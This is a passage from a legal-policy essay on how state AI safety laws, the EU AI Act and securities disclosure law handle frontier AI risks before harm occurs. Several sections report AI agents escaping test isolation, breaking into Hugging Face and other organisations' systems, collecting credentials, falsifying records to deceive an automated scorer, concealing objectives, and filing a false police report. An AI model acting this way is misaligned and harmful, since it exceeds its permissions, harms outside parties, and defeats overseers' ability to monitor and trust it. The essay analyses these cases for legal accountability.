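States have recovered far more money when the harm had already happened. In August 2026, Meta agreed to a $12.1 billion settlement with states that accused it of harming young users of its social networks. Bernard and Hendrix suggest that the deal may have encouraged the eight states that sued OpenAI on 14 October. Those states make many of the same arguments, including that the company misled parents about safety, collected children's data without proper consent and designed its product to keep people using it. They also mention rogue agents, and Iowa has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous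 agents. But most of the states' examples involve harm to users, such as suicides and dangerous medical advice.

The consumer protection laws that states use allow penalties without a loss, so formally its absence should not matter much. In a negotiation, however, it matters a great deal. Meta faced the prospect that witnesses would describe what had happened to their children and that jurors might well believe them. At $2,500 per violation, California would need to prove 4.84 million violations to reach $12.1 billion, and a judge seems unlikely to approve a penalty near that size for an attack whose known costs are a few million dollars.

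Dozens of states had sued Meta in October 2023, so the settlement took almost three years. At that pace, California's case against OpenAI would end in the second half of 2029, when the models that attacked Hugging Face will be long out of date. An order about how the company isolates and monitors its tests could still be useful then, but only an order issued before trial could affect the models it is training now.

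## Which AI laws penalise unsafe conduct before harm occurs?

California's suit against OpenAI relies on general laws about unfair competition and public nuisance, so the state has to persuade a judge that an unsafe AI test violates them. A legislature can make such cases easier by writing rules for AI developers and penalising anyone who breaks them, whether or not an accident follows. California, New York and the European Union have each passed such a law.

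### Safety rules and lawsuits compared

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, by the economist Shavell (1984), is the standard comparison between safety regulation and liability for accidents. Shavell argues that the choice between them depends on who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether it might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

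Companies usually know more about their own risks than regulators do, which favours liability over regulation. A company that expects to pay for accidents will use that knowledge to choose precautions, whereas a regulator may demand useless ones and miss the real danger. AI developers certainly know more about their models than any state agency does.

The case for regulation is stronger when a developer couldn't pay for all the harm it might cause or could escape a lawsuit, especially if the harm would be catastrophic. In the earlier example of a risky training method, the expected harm to everybody else was $1 billion a year, but the developer's expected loss was at most $100 million. If survivors had only an even chance of tracing the disaster to the developer and suing, its expected loss would fall to at most $50 million. The developer would have no financial reason to give up a method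 that earns it $300 million a year, but a regulator could forbid the method or require safeguards.

Liability usually costs less to run than regulation, because courts deal only with accidents that happen, while a regulator has to check every company. This advantage matters less for frontier AI, since only a few companies train the most capable models.

Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984) found that neither liability nor regulation alone reduces risk by the right amount, and that using both is generally better. For AI, the argument for adding safety rules to liability is strong, provided regulators can learn enough to write good ones.

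### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026, is partly meant to give the government that knowledge. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026) explains that the law relies on developers to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check their claims.

*California SB 53* (2025), reproduced by AGORA, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model trained using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained or started training such a model. Most duties fall on large frontier developers, whose revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year.

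SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evades human control, or carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight. The statute sets no minimum probability, so lawyers could argue over whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is "material".

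A large developer must:

- publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, including those from using its models internally
- publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new frontier model
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from internal use, normally every three months
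- report a "critical safety incident" to that office within 15 days of discovering it, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework.

Smaller frontier developers have some of these duties, but the penalties apply only to large ones. A start-up that has raised billions of dollars but earns little could therefore ignore SB 53 without risking a fine under it.

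Only the Attorney General can seek the penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that legislators weakened the bill after lobbying by the technology industry.

SB 53 does not give the Attorney General power to stop a release, but it leaves other legal remedies in place. Since the Unfair Competition Law covers any unlawful business practice, the state could probably use it to seek an injunction against a developer that violates SB 53.

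### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed a much tougher bill in June 2025. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, no large developer could have deployed a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage. The law firm Willkie (2025) says the state could have sought an injunction and penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

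Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December on condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble SB 53. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California regulating development frontier AI models*. The final version no longer bans unreasonably dangerous models. It also lowers the maximum penalties to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*.

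The final text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, copies California's definitions of frontier models, large developers and catastrophic risk, but is stricter in other respects. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has happened. Their frameworks must describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, a phrase that SB 53 lacks. A new office within the state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules under the act.

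Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* forbids large developers to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with that office and paying a share of its costs. The requirement resembles a licence, but the statement mostly covers names, addresses and owners, and the section does not let the office reject it because a model is dangerous. A developer that fails to file can be fined at most $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, plus what it owes.

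Governor Hochul has suggested that New York could go further and require safeguards such as a "kill switch" (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). The act lets the office add reporting and publication requirements, so developers could argue that a mandatory kill switch would need a new statute.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, covers more models. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European Commission can also designate a model trained with less computation because of its abilities or reach. Systemic risk means a risk from the most capable models that could spread widely and significantly affect the EU, for example by harming public health, safety or fundamental rights, with no minimum number of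 deaths.

Developers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which sets reporting deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

These duties began in August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026. Developers of models that were already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. The maximum fine is 3% of a developer's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer for refusing.

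The Act gives individuals no right to compensation, but approved consumer organisations can enforce it under the EU's directive on collective lawsuits. They can seek an injunction without proving that any consumer has suffered a loss. No court seems to have decided whether they could do this against a developer that had failed to assess a catastrophic risk.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
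| Training threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^26 operations | 10^25, or by designation |
| Incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | Without undue delay |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; state office for registration | European Commission |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Private suits | No right to seek penalties | The act creates none | Possibly injunctions for consumer groups |
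| Power to stop a release | Not in the act itself | Only the registration rule | Yes |

### Broken promises and unsafe conduct

SB 53 and the RAISE Act penalise a developer for failing to publish or submit a required document, making a misleading statement, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. Neither law prohibits running an unreasonable risk.

Suppose one developer promises in its framework not to test hacking agents until an outside firm has checked their isolation from the internet, while another promises "appropriate precautions". If both run the same test without an outside check, the first has clearly violated the law, but the second can argue that its precautions were appropriate. This gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since a more careful promise carries more legal risk.

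Ambiguous wording in a developer's framework may make SB 53 harder to enforce. In February 2026, the law's second month, the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required for models with high hacking ability. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if a model could also act independently for long periods. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, but a judge may hesitate to impose a penalty for breaking an unclear rule.

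Developers can also change their frameworks. Both states require a developer to publish a material change and its justification within 30 days, but neither requires approval, so a developer can apparently weaken an inconvenient commitment before explaining why.

New York's original ban would have dealt with much of this, because it would have made an unreasonable risk illegal whatever the company had promised. The Disruptive Competition Project, a technology trade association's blog, objected that the bill gave no criteria for an appropriate safeguard. The objection is fair, but negligence law has long required reasonable care without listing every precaution, and regulators can publish examples. The EU takes a middle course by imposing a general duty to reduce systemic risk and explaining in a detailed code how a developer can meet it. A developer that fully follows a poor framework could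 still violate the EU law.

However, the ban would probably not have covered the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, because evaluating a model did not count as deploying it in an early text of the bill on the New York State Senate website.

### When must a developer report a near miss?

The two states' definition of a critical safety incident excludes most near misses. It covers the theft or alteration of a model if this causes death or injury, a loss of control that causes death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. The committee analysis shows that late amendments to SB 53 limited some of these categories to incidents that cause harm.

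The remaining category does not require harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it is exempt. The Hugging Face break-in arguably qualifies if the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations, because the agents evaded their restrictions and falsified some records in a test that OpenAI had designed to measure hacking, not deception. OpenAI could reply that the agents mostly deceived an automated scorer, and that the falsified records were too minor to show an increased risk of catastrophe.

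A shorter reporting deadline could give officials time to act before an attack. On 5 July, OpenAI's staff found evidence that agents had taken control of an internal service. If that was already a critical safety incident, California's deadline for reporting it was 20 July, a week after the attack on Hugging Face ended. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 8 July, three days before the attack on Hugging Face's platform began. An official who received that report might have asked OpenAI to pause the test.

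Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* reports that OpenAI has since sent incident notices to 100 outside organisations. The notices concern cases in which its models got past security controls, may have disrupted an online service or otherwise harmed outside websites. A case would probably not meet the statutory definition unless it involved serious deception of OpenAI itself. New York's original bill would have covered incidents that provided "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". That is a better test because near misses are valuable as warnings, and an incident gives the same warning whether or not it injures anyone.

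### How large are the fines?

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's account of its securities filing. That is about $185 million a day, or $128,000 a minute. The table compares the maximum fines with that revenue and shows how many violations the state would have to prove for penalties to match the $300 million a year that the risky training method earns.

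| Law | Maximum fine | Time for Anthropic to earn it | Violations needed to reach $300 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | 8 minutes | 300 |
| RAISE Act, final version | $1 million, then $3 million | 8 minutes, then 23 minutes | 101 |
| RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | $10 million, then $30 million | 78 minutes, then 4 hours | 11 |
| EU AI Act | About $2 billion | 11 days | 1 |

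The EU figure assumes a full year of revenue at the third quarter's rate, or $68 billion. A fine in 2026 would depend on turnover in 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was $1.4 billion, and a full year at that rate would make the maximum fine about $170 million.

The American fines are too small to make a wealthy developer give up a profitable risk. A state might multiply them by treating each day or each model as a separate violation, but neither statute has a rule for counting violations. The laws are more likely to influence developers by making unsafe conduct unlawful, because unlawful conduct can support an injunction or an oversight claim against directors who knew about it.

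### Capable models below the threshold

Both states use training computation as a stand-in for danger. On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

This probably does not exempt Anthropic as a company. SB 53 covers anyone who "has trained" a frontier model, so one model above the threshold is enough, and Kaplan's "most" suggests that there was at least one. But the framework, release reports and summaries of internal risks only have to cover the developer's frontier models. Reporting incidents that involve smaller models is "encouraged, but not required". SB 53 would therefore require no risk summary for an Anthropic model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations, however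 dangerous it was, whereas the EU would presume that the same model posed systemic risk.

Later training counts towards a model's total computation, so a model that took 8 × 10^25 operations to train at first and another 3 × 10^25 to refine is above the threshold. A model above the threshold is covered even if the company uses it only internally. SB 53's whistleblower rules also apply to a frontier developer's smaller general-purpose models.

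However, a developer can train a smaller model on a large model's answers, a technique called distillation, and release only the smaller model. SB 53 does not say that the computing power used to train the large model counts towards the smaller model's total. New York's original bill expressly covered distilled models, but the final version does not mention them.

California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to these definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can adopt them. OpenAI has urged Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" requirements, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). A rule based on a model's capabilities would match the danger more closely, but developers would not always know in advance whether it covered their model. A sensible compromise would cover any model that exceeds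 either a computing threshold or a score on specified tests of dangerous capabilities, so that neither measure has to be reliable alone.

### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have collected a penalty under SB 53. Its complaint against OpenAI alleges that the company failed to set up continuous monitoring required by its own safety policy. If that policy was part of the framework OpenAI had published under SB 53, the failure could be a violation even if no agent had escaped.

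New York cannot enforce the RAISE Act until January, but it has begun to prepare. Attorney General Letitia James announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November, and the new state office has opened registration, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026). The European Commission does not appear to have fined any developer over systemic risk.

Most states do not employ the experts needed to check whether developers follow their frameworks, and some legislators hope that private auditors can help. An audit can reveal that a company has broken its commitments, though it cannot make up for commitments that were too weak. ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026) reports that Illinois passed a law in 2026 requiring large AI companies to undergo independent audits every year. California has passed two laws on auditors,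 one of which will bar unregistered people from carrying out certain AI audits from 2029.

### Federal attempts to replace state laws

President Trump's executive order of 11 December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The order cannot repeal state laws. Overriding them, known as pre-emption, takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill.

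Without such an act, the government or a developer could argue that state AI laws unconstitutionally burden trade between states. The Supreme Court made this argument harder in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). It upheld a California law on how pigs must be housed if their meat is sold in the state, even though most of the farmers affected were in other states. A law that requires disclosures about models used in the state seems at least as easy to defend.

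In autumn 2026 the Trump administration chose self-regulation. Executives of leading AI companies met President Trump and endorsed that approach while California's governor was deciding which AI bills to sign, according to WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). Duball reports that OpenAI and other developers committed to more internal oversight and independent audits under a nonbinding framework. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had circulated an early draft of the framework and called the result "a start". An OpenAI executive acknowledged that the companies still had to make the commitments more specific.

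A voluntary framework does not override SB 53 or the RAISE Act. It could expose companies to some legal risk, because a company that publicly promises an audit and skips it may have deceived consumers. But the companies drafted the commitments and can abandon them, and vaguer commitments make deception harder to prove. The framework is therefore a poor substitute for a statute, though it might get audits started while Congress decides.

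### Bills that would go further

The most far-reaching bill in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. According to Reason magazine, Casar has also called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Under a ban, enforcers do not have to prove that a particular project is unreasonably dangerous, but legislators have to define the forbidden systems precisely enough that courts do not also stop harmless research.

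The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, is closer to licensing. It would bar developers from deploying an advanced model unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day, or at least $365 million over a year, which would outweigh the profit from the risky training method. The AI LEAD Act, another 2025 Senate bill, would let individuals sue AI developers over defective products, but only after harm. Neither bill appears to have passed, and a bill that has not passed by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

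States are also considering stricter rules. A 2026 Minnesota bill calls for protections that "appropriately reduce the risk of critical harm", which is close to the wording of New York's original bill.

### Should private people be able to enforce these laws?

The best argument for private suits is that attorneys general may not act. They have few AI specialists, they face elections, and an AI company may be one of their state's largest taxpayers. One model is the federal Clean Water Act, which lets people sue a polluter for violating its permit if they first give 60 days' notice and the government is not already prosecuting. Any penalty goes to the US Treasury. In *Friends of the Earth v. Laidlaw* (2000), the Supreme Court let an environmental group seek penalties even though the trial judge had found no proven harm to the environment. The group's members had standing because they reasonably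 feared the pollution and had stopped using the river.

The main objection to private lawsuits is that private plaintiffs have different incentives from the public. Before 2004, lawyers in California threatened to sue over small violations to obtain settlements, and a competitor could use a suit to delay a rival's model. Developers might also promise less in their frameworks and report fewer doubtful incidents. In federal court, a legislature's permission to sue would not be enough, because *TransUnion* requires a concrete injury even when the defendant has broken a statute.

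According to WilmerHale, California's legislature passed one law in its 2026 session that lets a child sue after suffering "an actual harm" from a companion chatbot, and another that abolished private suits under parts of the state's privacy law. The other AI and privacy bills left enforcement to officials.

A company like Hugging Face may already have a way to enforce SB 53. Only the Attorney General can seek the statute's civil penalty, but the statute does not expressly prohibit other suits. The California Supreme Court held in *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) that a business practice can be unlawful under the Unfair Competition Law even if the statute it violates gives private people no right to sue. A plaintiff could therefore ask for an injunction if it had lost money, which excludes someone who had lost nothing, like the nurse in Oakland.

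A narrow right to sue would be worth adding for people in the nurse's position. It should allow only injunctions against clear violations, such as skipping a promised safety check. Plaintiffs who win should recover their legal fees but receive no damages or share of penalties. The attorney general should have the first chance to act, but a 60-day wait would be too long for AI. OpenAI resumed its test on 7 July, and the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems within a week.

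Even then, the nurse would have to find out about the violation. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both exempt incident reports and assessments of internal risks from public-records requests. The exemptions protect security details and may encourage companies to report candidly, but they also mean private plaintiffs would usually have to rely on what the company publishes or an employee reveals.

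## Does disclosure law reach risks that have not materialised?

Securities law, which governs the sale of shares, forbids a company to mislead investors about the danger of an experiment, though it does not stop the company from running it. Because the misleading statement is itself the violation, a company can be sued over what it publishes even if no accident follows.

In 2024 Alphabet, Google's parent company, settled a shareholder lawsuit for $350 million over a security flaw that had apparently hurt nobody. Google found the flaw in its social network Google+ in March 2018. The flaw had potentially exposed private data from up to 500,000 accounts. Google fixed it, found no evidence that anyone had misused the data, and did not disclose the flaw. In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet told investors that the risks it faced had not materially changed. The share price fell when the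 Wall Street Journal revealed the flaw that October, and shareholders sued. The Ninth Circuit let the main claims proceed in 2021. The settlement was 350 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

### When is an unlikely disaster material?

A misleading statement is unlawful only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court explained how to apply this test to events that may never happen. Basic, an industrial company, had falsely denied three times that it was discussing a merger. The Court told judges to weigh both how likely the event is and how much it would affect the company.

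The developer in the earlier example had an expected loss of $100 million a year, or 0.1% of its value. Many accountants start from a rule of thumb that amounts below 5% are immaterial, so a lawyer could argue that the developer need not mention the danger. If an internal study put the yearly chance of a disaster that bankrupts the company at 1 in 20 instead of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss would rise to $5 billion, or 5% of its value. Executives who read that study but kept telling investors that the danger was remote would be hiding a material fact.

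The answer is uncertain between those figures, because the Court did not tell judges just to multiply the probability of a loss by its size. If a company has a 1 in 100 chance each year of losing everything, the expected loss for the year is only 1% of its value, but most investors would probably want to know that the chance of losing everything within ten years is nearly 10%.

The test counts only what matters to investors as investors. The developer could therefore leave out the much larger expected harm to the rest of the world, unless that harm was likely to lead to lawsuits, regulation or lost customers. Chakravorti (2026) observes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing presents the harms it lists as possible costs to Anthropic. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a separate "Public Risk Statement" about the harms to everyone else.

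Human extinction fits the materiality test badly. It would wipe out an investor's government bonds along with their Anthropic shares, so the risk gives them no reason to prefer the bonds. The State of AI, a website about the industry, argued before Anthropic's filing that an extinction warning would be either "the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error". Materiality is easier to establish for a smaller catastrophe that would ruin the developer but leave the rest of the economy intact.

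### Who has to show a loss?

Most private securities fraud suits rely on Rule 10b-5, the main antifraud rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates share markets. Only people who bought or sold shares can sue, and they must show that the defendant lied deliberately or recklessly and that the lie cost them money. In *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005), investors said that a drug company had misled them about the prospects of an asthma device, and that they were injured as soon as they paid an inflated price. The Supreme Court disagreed, because an investor who resells before the truth comes out gets the inflated price back. Investors must therefore show that the falsehood caused a later loss, usually a fall in the share price when the truth emerged. If an AI developer conceals a danger, investors cannot recover damages under the rule until they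 have suffered such a loss.

The SEC does not have to prove that anyone believed a false statement or lost money. For some claims, it only has to show carelessness. It can ask a court for an injunction, penalties, or an order barring someone from serving as a director of a public company. Congress set the highest penalties for fraud that caused substantial losses or "created a significant risk of substantial losses", so they can apply even when no one has lost money.

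The SEC has used these powers over claims about safety. In 2022 Boeing paid $200 million to settle charges that it had misled investors about the 737 MAX. A month after the first crash, the company had called the aircraft "as safe as any airplane that has ever flown the skies", although it had identified a safety problem in the flight-control software. But the SEC acted almost four years after that statement, long after the second crash.

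Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 gives buyers in a share offering a third kind of claim. If the registration statement, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact that the law requires, the company is liable even if the mistake was innocent. Its directors and the banks that sold the shares are also liable unless they prove that they investigated properly. This gives people outside the company's management a reason to check its safety claims before anything goes wrong.

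Damages depend on the share price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83 and raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*), which implies about 980 million shares. Suppose the registration statement hid a serious danger, and news of it has pushed the price down to $60 by the time buyers sue. Damages could then reach $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion for the whole offering. Someone who paid $97, roughly the first-day closing price (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*), also gets at most $23, because anything paid above the offering price doesn't count towards damages. If the shares trade at $90 when the suit begins, the damages are zero, no matter how serious the hidden danger was. Anthropic can also subtract any part of the fall that it proves had another cause.

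| | Private fraud suit | Suit over an offering | SEC action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sues | Buyers or sellers of shares | Buyers who can trace their shares to the offering | The SEC |
| Fault | Intent or recklessness | None for the company | Sometimes only carelessness |
| Loss | A loss the falsehood caused | A price below the offering price | None |

Section 11 claims also expire no later than three years after the offering. If Anthropic's registration statement concealed a danger that nobody discovers until 2030, buyers will be too late to sue under Section 11.

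### Silence, half-truths and forecasts

A company can often avoid liability for fraud by saying nothing. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), a subsidiary of Macquarie stored a high-sulphur fuel oil that new international shipping rules would largely drive off the market. Macquarie did not discuss the rules in its filings, and its share price fell about 41% when it announced a drop in storage business. The Supreme Court unanimously held that investors cannot use Rule 10b-5 to sue over a pure omission, even if another rule required the company to disclose the information. They can sue over half-truths, which are statements that mislead by leaving something out.

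Suppose a developer has seen its agents escape from a test. If it has never described its testing, its silence is probably a pure omission, but if it has told investors that it tests its models in isolated networks, leaving out the escape makes that statement a half-truth. Developers therefore have a reason to say less about safety, much as SB 53 gives them a reason to promise less in their frameworks. The SEC can still act against a company that omits required information from its periodic reports, and Section 11 expressly covers the omission of required facts from a registration statement.

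A 1995 statute generally bars private plaintiffs from suing a listed company over a forecast if the company accompanied it with meaningful warnings, or if the plaintiffs cannot prove that the speaker knew it was false. The statute does not restrict the SEC, and it excludes initial public offerings, so it did not cover Anthropic's filing, though it can cover forecasts in the company's later reports. For the filing, Anthropic could rely on a less certain doctrine, developed by judges, that specific warnings can make a forecast harmless. Neither protection covers a false statement about the present, such as a claim that a network is isolated when it isn't.

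### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic filed its registration statement on 26 October 2026. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page document, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for SpaceX, which now owns the AI developer xAI. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that autonomous systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention". It also said that an accident at another developer could damage its business through a public backlash and new regulation.

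*Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that, because its models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, a model with the wrong goals could undermine that work or the training of later models. Anthropic acknowledged that models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that it might become less able to measure this problem. It also doubted that the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophe.

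Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic plays down the danger "quite a lot" to sound like a normal company, though other readers found its warnings extreme. He says it mentions existential risk only briefly and treats models with the wrong goals as an ordinary engineering problem. Nolan reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. A 10% chance of losing a company worth $1.5 trillion has an expected cost of $150 billion, which is plainly material. An investor could argue that saying AI "could" pose such a risk is a half-truth when the chief executive thinks it that likely.

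The argument that Anthropic hid the estimate from investors would probably fail, since Amodei gave it in public. The argument would be much stronger if executives had a higher estimate that they shared only inside the company.

Outsiders cannot yet make the same comparison for OpenAI because its June filing was a confidential draft. The company must publish the document at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. The California Attorney General already alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it controlled its tests, so the company's lawyers will presumably be careful about repeating those assurances. Fraud law also applies to private companies. In 2018 the SEC charged Theranos, a private blood-testing company, with raising more than $700 million through false claims about its technology.

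### Does a frank warning protect the company?

A general risk warning mostly protects a company against claims by investors. If a Claude model caused a disaster and Anthropic's shares collapsed, the company could answer that it had warned investors this might happen. The investors would have to point to something more specific that it had concealed, for instance that engineers knew a particular test network was open to the internet.

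The same warning may hurt the company in other lawsuits. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic told investors its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation". A person injured by an escaped agent could quote the filing to show that the company foresaw the danger, which is part of proving negligence. A shareholder with an oversight claim could point out that most of the directors had to sign the filing, so those directors could not say they had never heard of the risk. After the second Boeing decision, however, a general warning to the public is probably too vague to count as a red flag.

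A warning can also mislead if it describes something that has already happened as a possibility. Facebook told investors that misuse of its users' data could harm its business, when it had known since 2015 that Cambridge Analytica had improperly obtained such data. It paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 to settle the resulting charges. Shareholders also sued, and the Ninth Circuit let part of their case proceed in 2023. The Supreme Court heard Facebook's appeal in 2024 but dismissed it without deciding the question. The Ninth Circuit's approach therefore still applies in California, where Anthropic and OpenAI are based, although the Sixth Circuit has been less willing to treat risk warnings as statements about the past.

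Anthropic seems to have taken this lesson seriously. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, the company disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In one incident, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic added that it had found no evidence of models pursuing goals beyond their tasks or trying to evade oversight.

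That last sentence carries more legal risk than the statements about extinction, because it describes the past and documents could contradict it. The suit by the Irreplaceable Education Fund and other nonprofits lists further incidents, including the false report to the Philadelphia police, which it attributes to an Anthropic model. News organisations had covered that report two weeks before the filing, so even if Anthropic had omitted it, investors would struggle to show that the omission deceived the market. They could show this more easily if the omitted incident were known only to staff.

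The SEC may be less interested in such cases than it was. In October 2024 it fined the technology company Unisys $4 million for describing cyberattacks as hypothetical when Unisys knew that hackers had already got in. Two Republican commissioners dissented, and Republicans now control the agency. The SEC had also sued SolarWinds over its cybersecurity statements, but a judge dismissed most of the case in 2024 and the SEC dropped the rest in November 2025. The SEC appears not to have brought a case yet over an AI developer's statements on catastrophic risk.

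### How hidden dangers come to light

All these claims depend on somebody discovering what the company left out. Delaware law lets shareholders inspect some corporate records, and shareholders can also ask a company for a public report. Under SEC rules, an investor who has held $25,000 of a listed company's shares for a year, or $2,000 for three years, can propose a resolution for the annual meeting. In 2024 the AFL-CIO, a federation of American trade unions, asked Apple to report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it had adopted. The proposal failed with 37.5% of the vote, though it had far more support than ClientEarth had at Shell.

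Votes on shareholder proposals are usually advisory, and companies have recently had more freedom to leave proposals off the ballot. In November 2025, SEC staff announced that they would stop reviewing most companies' reasons for excluding proposals for the coming proxy season. At Anthropic, people who bought shares in the offering cannot meet the one-year holding requirement until November 2027, and the founders can defeat any proposal because they hold 50.1% of the votes. A proposal could still embarrass the board into answering a question, but an employee who has seen the test results is a much better source of information.

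An employee who gives the SEC original information that leads to sanctions of more than $1 million receives between 10% and 30% of the money collected. On a penalty the size of Boeing's, that would be $20 million to $60 million. Companies may not use confidentiality agreements to stop people from contacting the agency. In July 2024 whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had done this by making employees give up their right to an award and seek permission before speaking to regulators. OpenAI said it had already removed restrictive terms from its exit agreements. The SEC does not appear to have announced any action over the complaint.

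The SEC's whistleblower programme rewards people for exposing violations of securities law, so an employee who knows that a model is dangerous must also show that the company misled investors. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court limited the programme's main protection against retaliation to people who had reported to the SEC before the company punished them. The older Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees of listed companies who report suspected fraud to their managers, but a warning only about safety may not count as a report of fraud.

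SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger before any harm has occurred. A frontier developer may not punish an employee for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable manager that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public because of a catastrophic risk. The employee needs only reasonable cause to believe this. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue, and can recover legal fees after winning. But these rules protect only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A contractor, or an engineer from another team who notices a problem, would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which mainly covers reports of illegal conduct.

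Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and pass its contents to their officers and directors at least once a quarter. A clear warning passed on this way would provide the evidence needed for an oversight claim, because directors could no longer say that nobody told them. But quarterly reports may arrive too late. The alert at OpenAI on 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, so a warning sent through the channel could have reached the board long after the attack.

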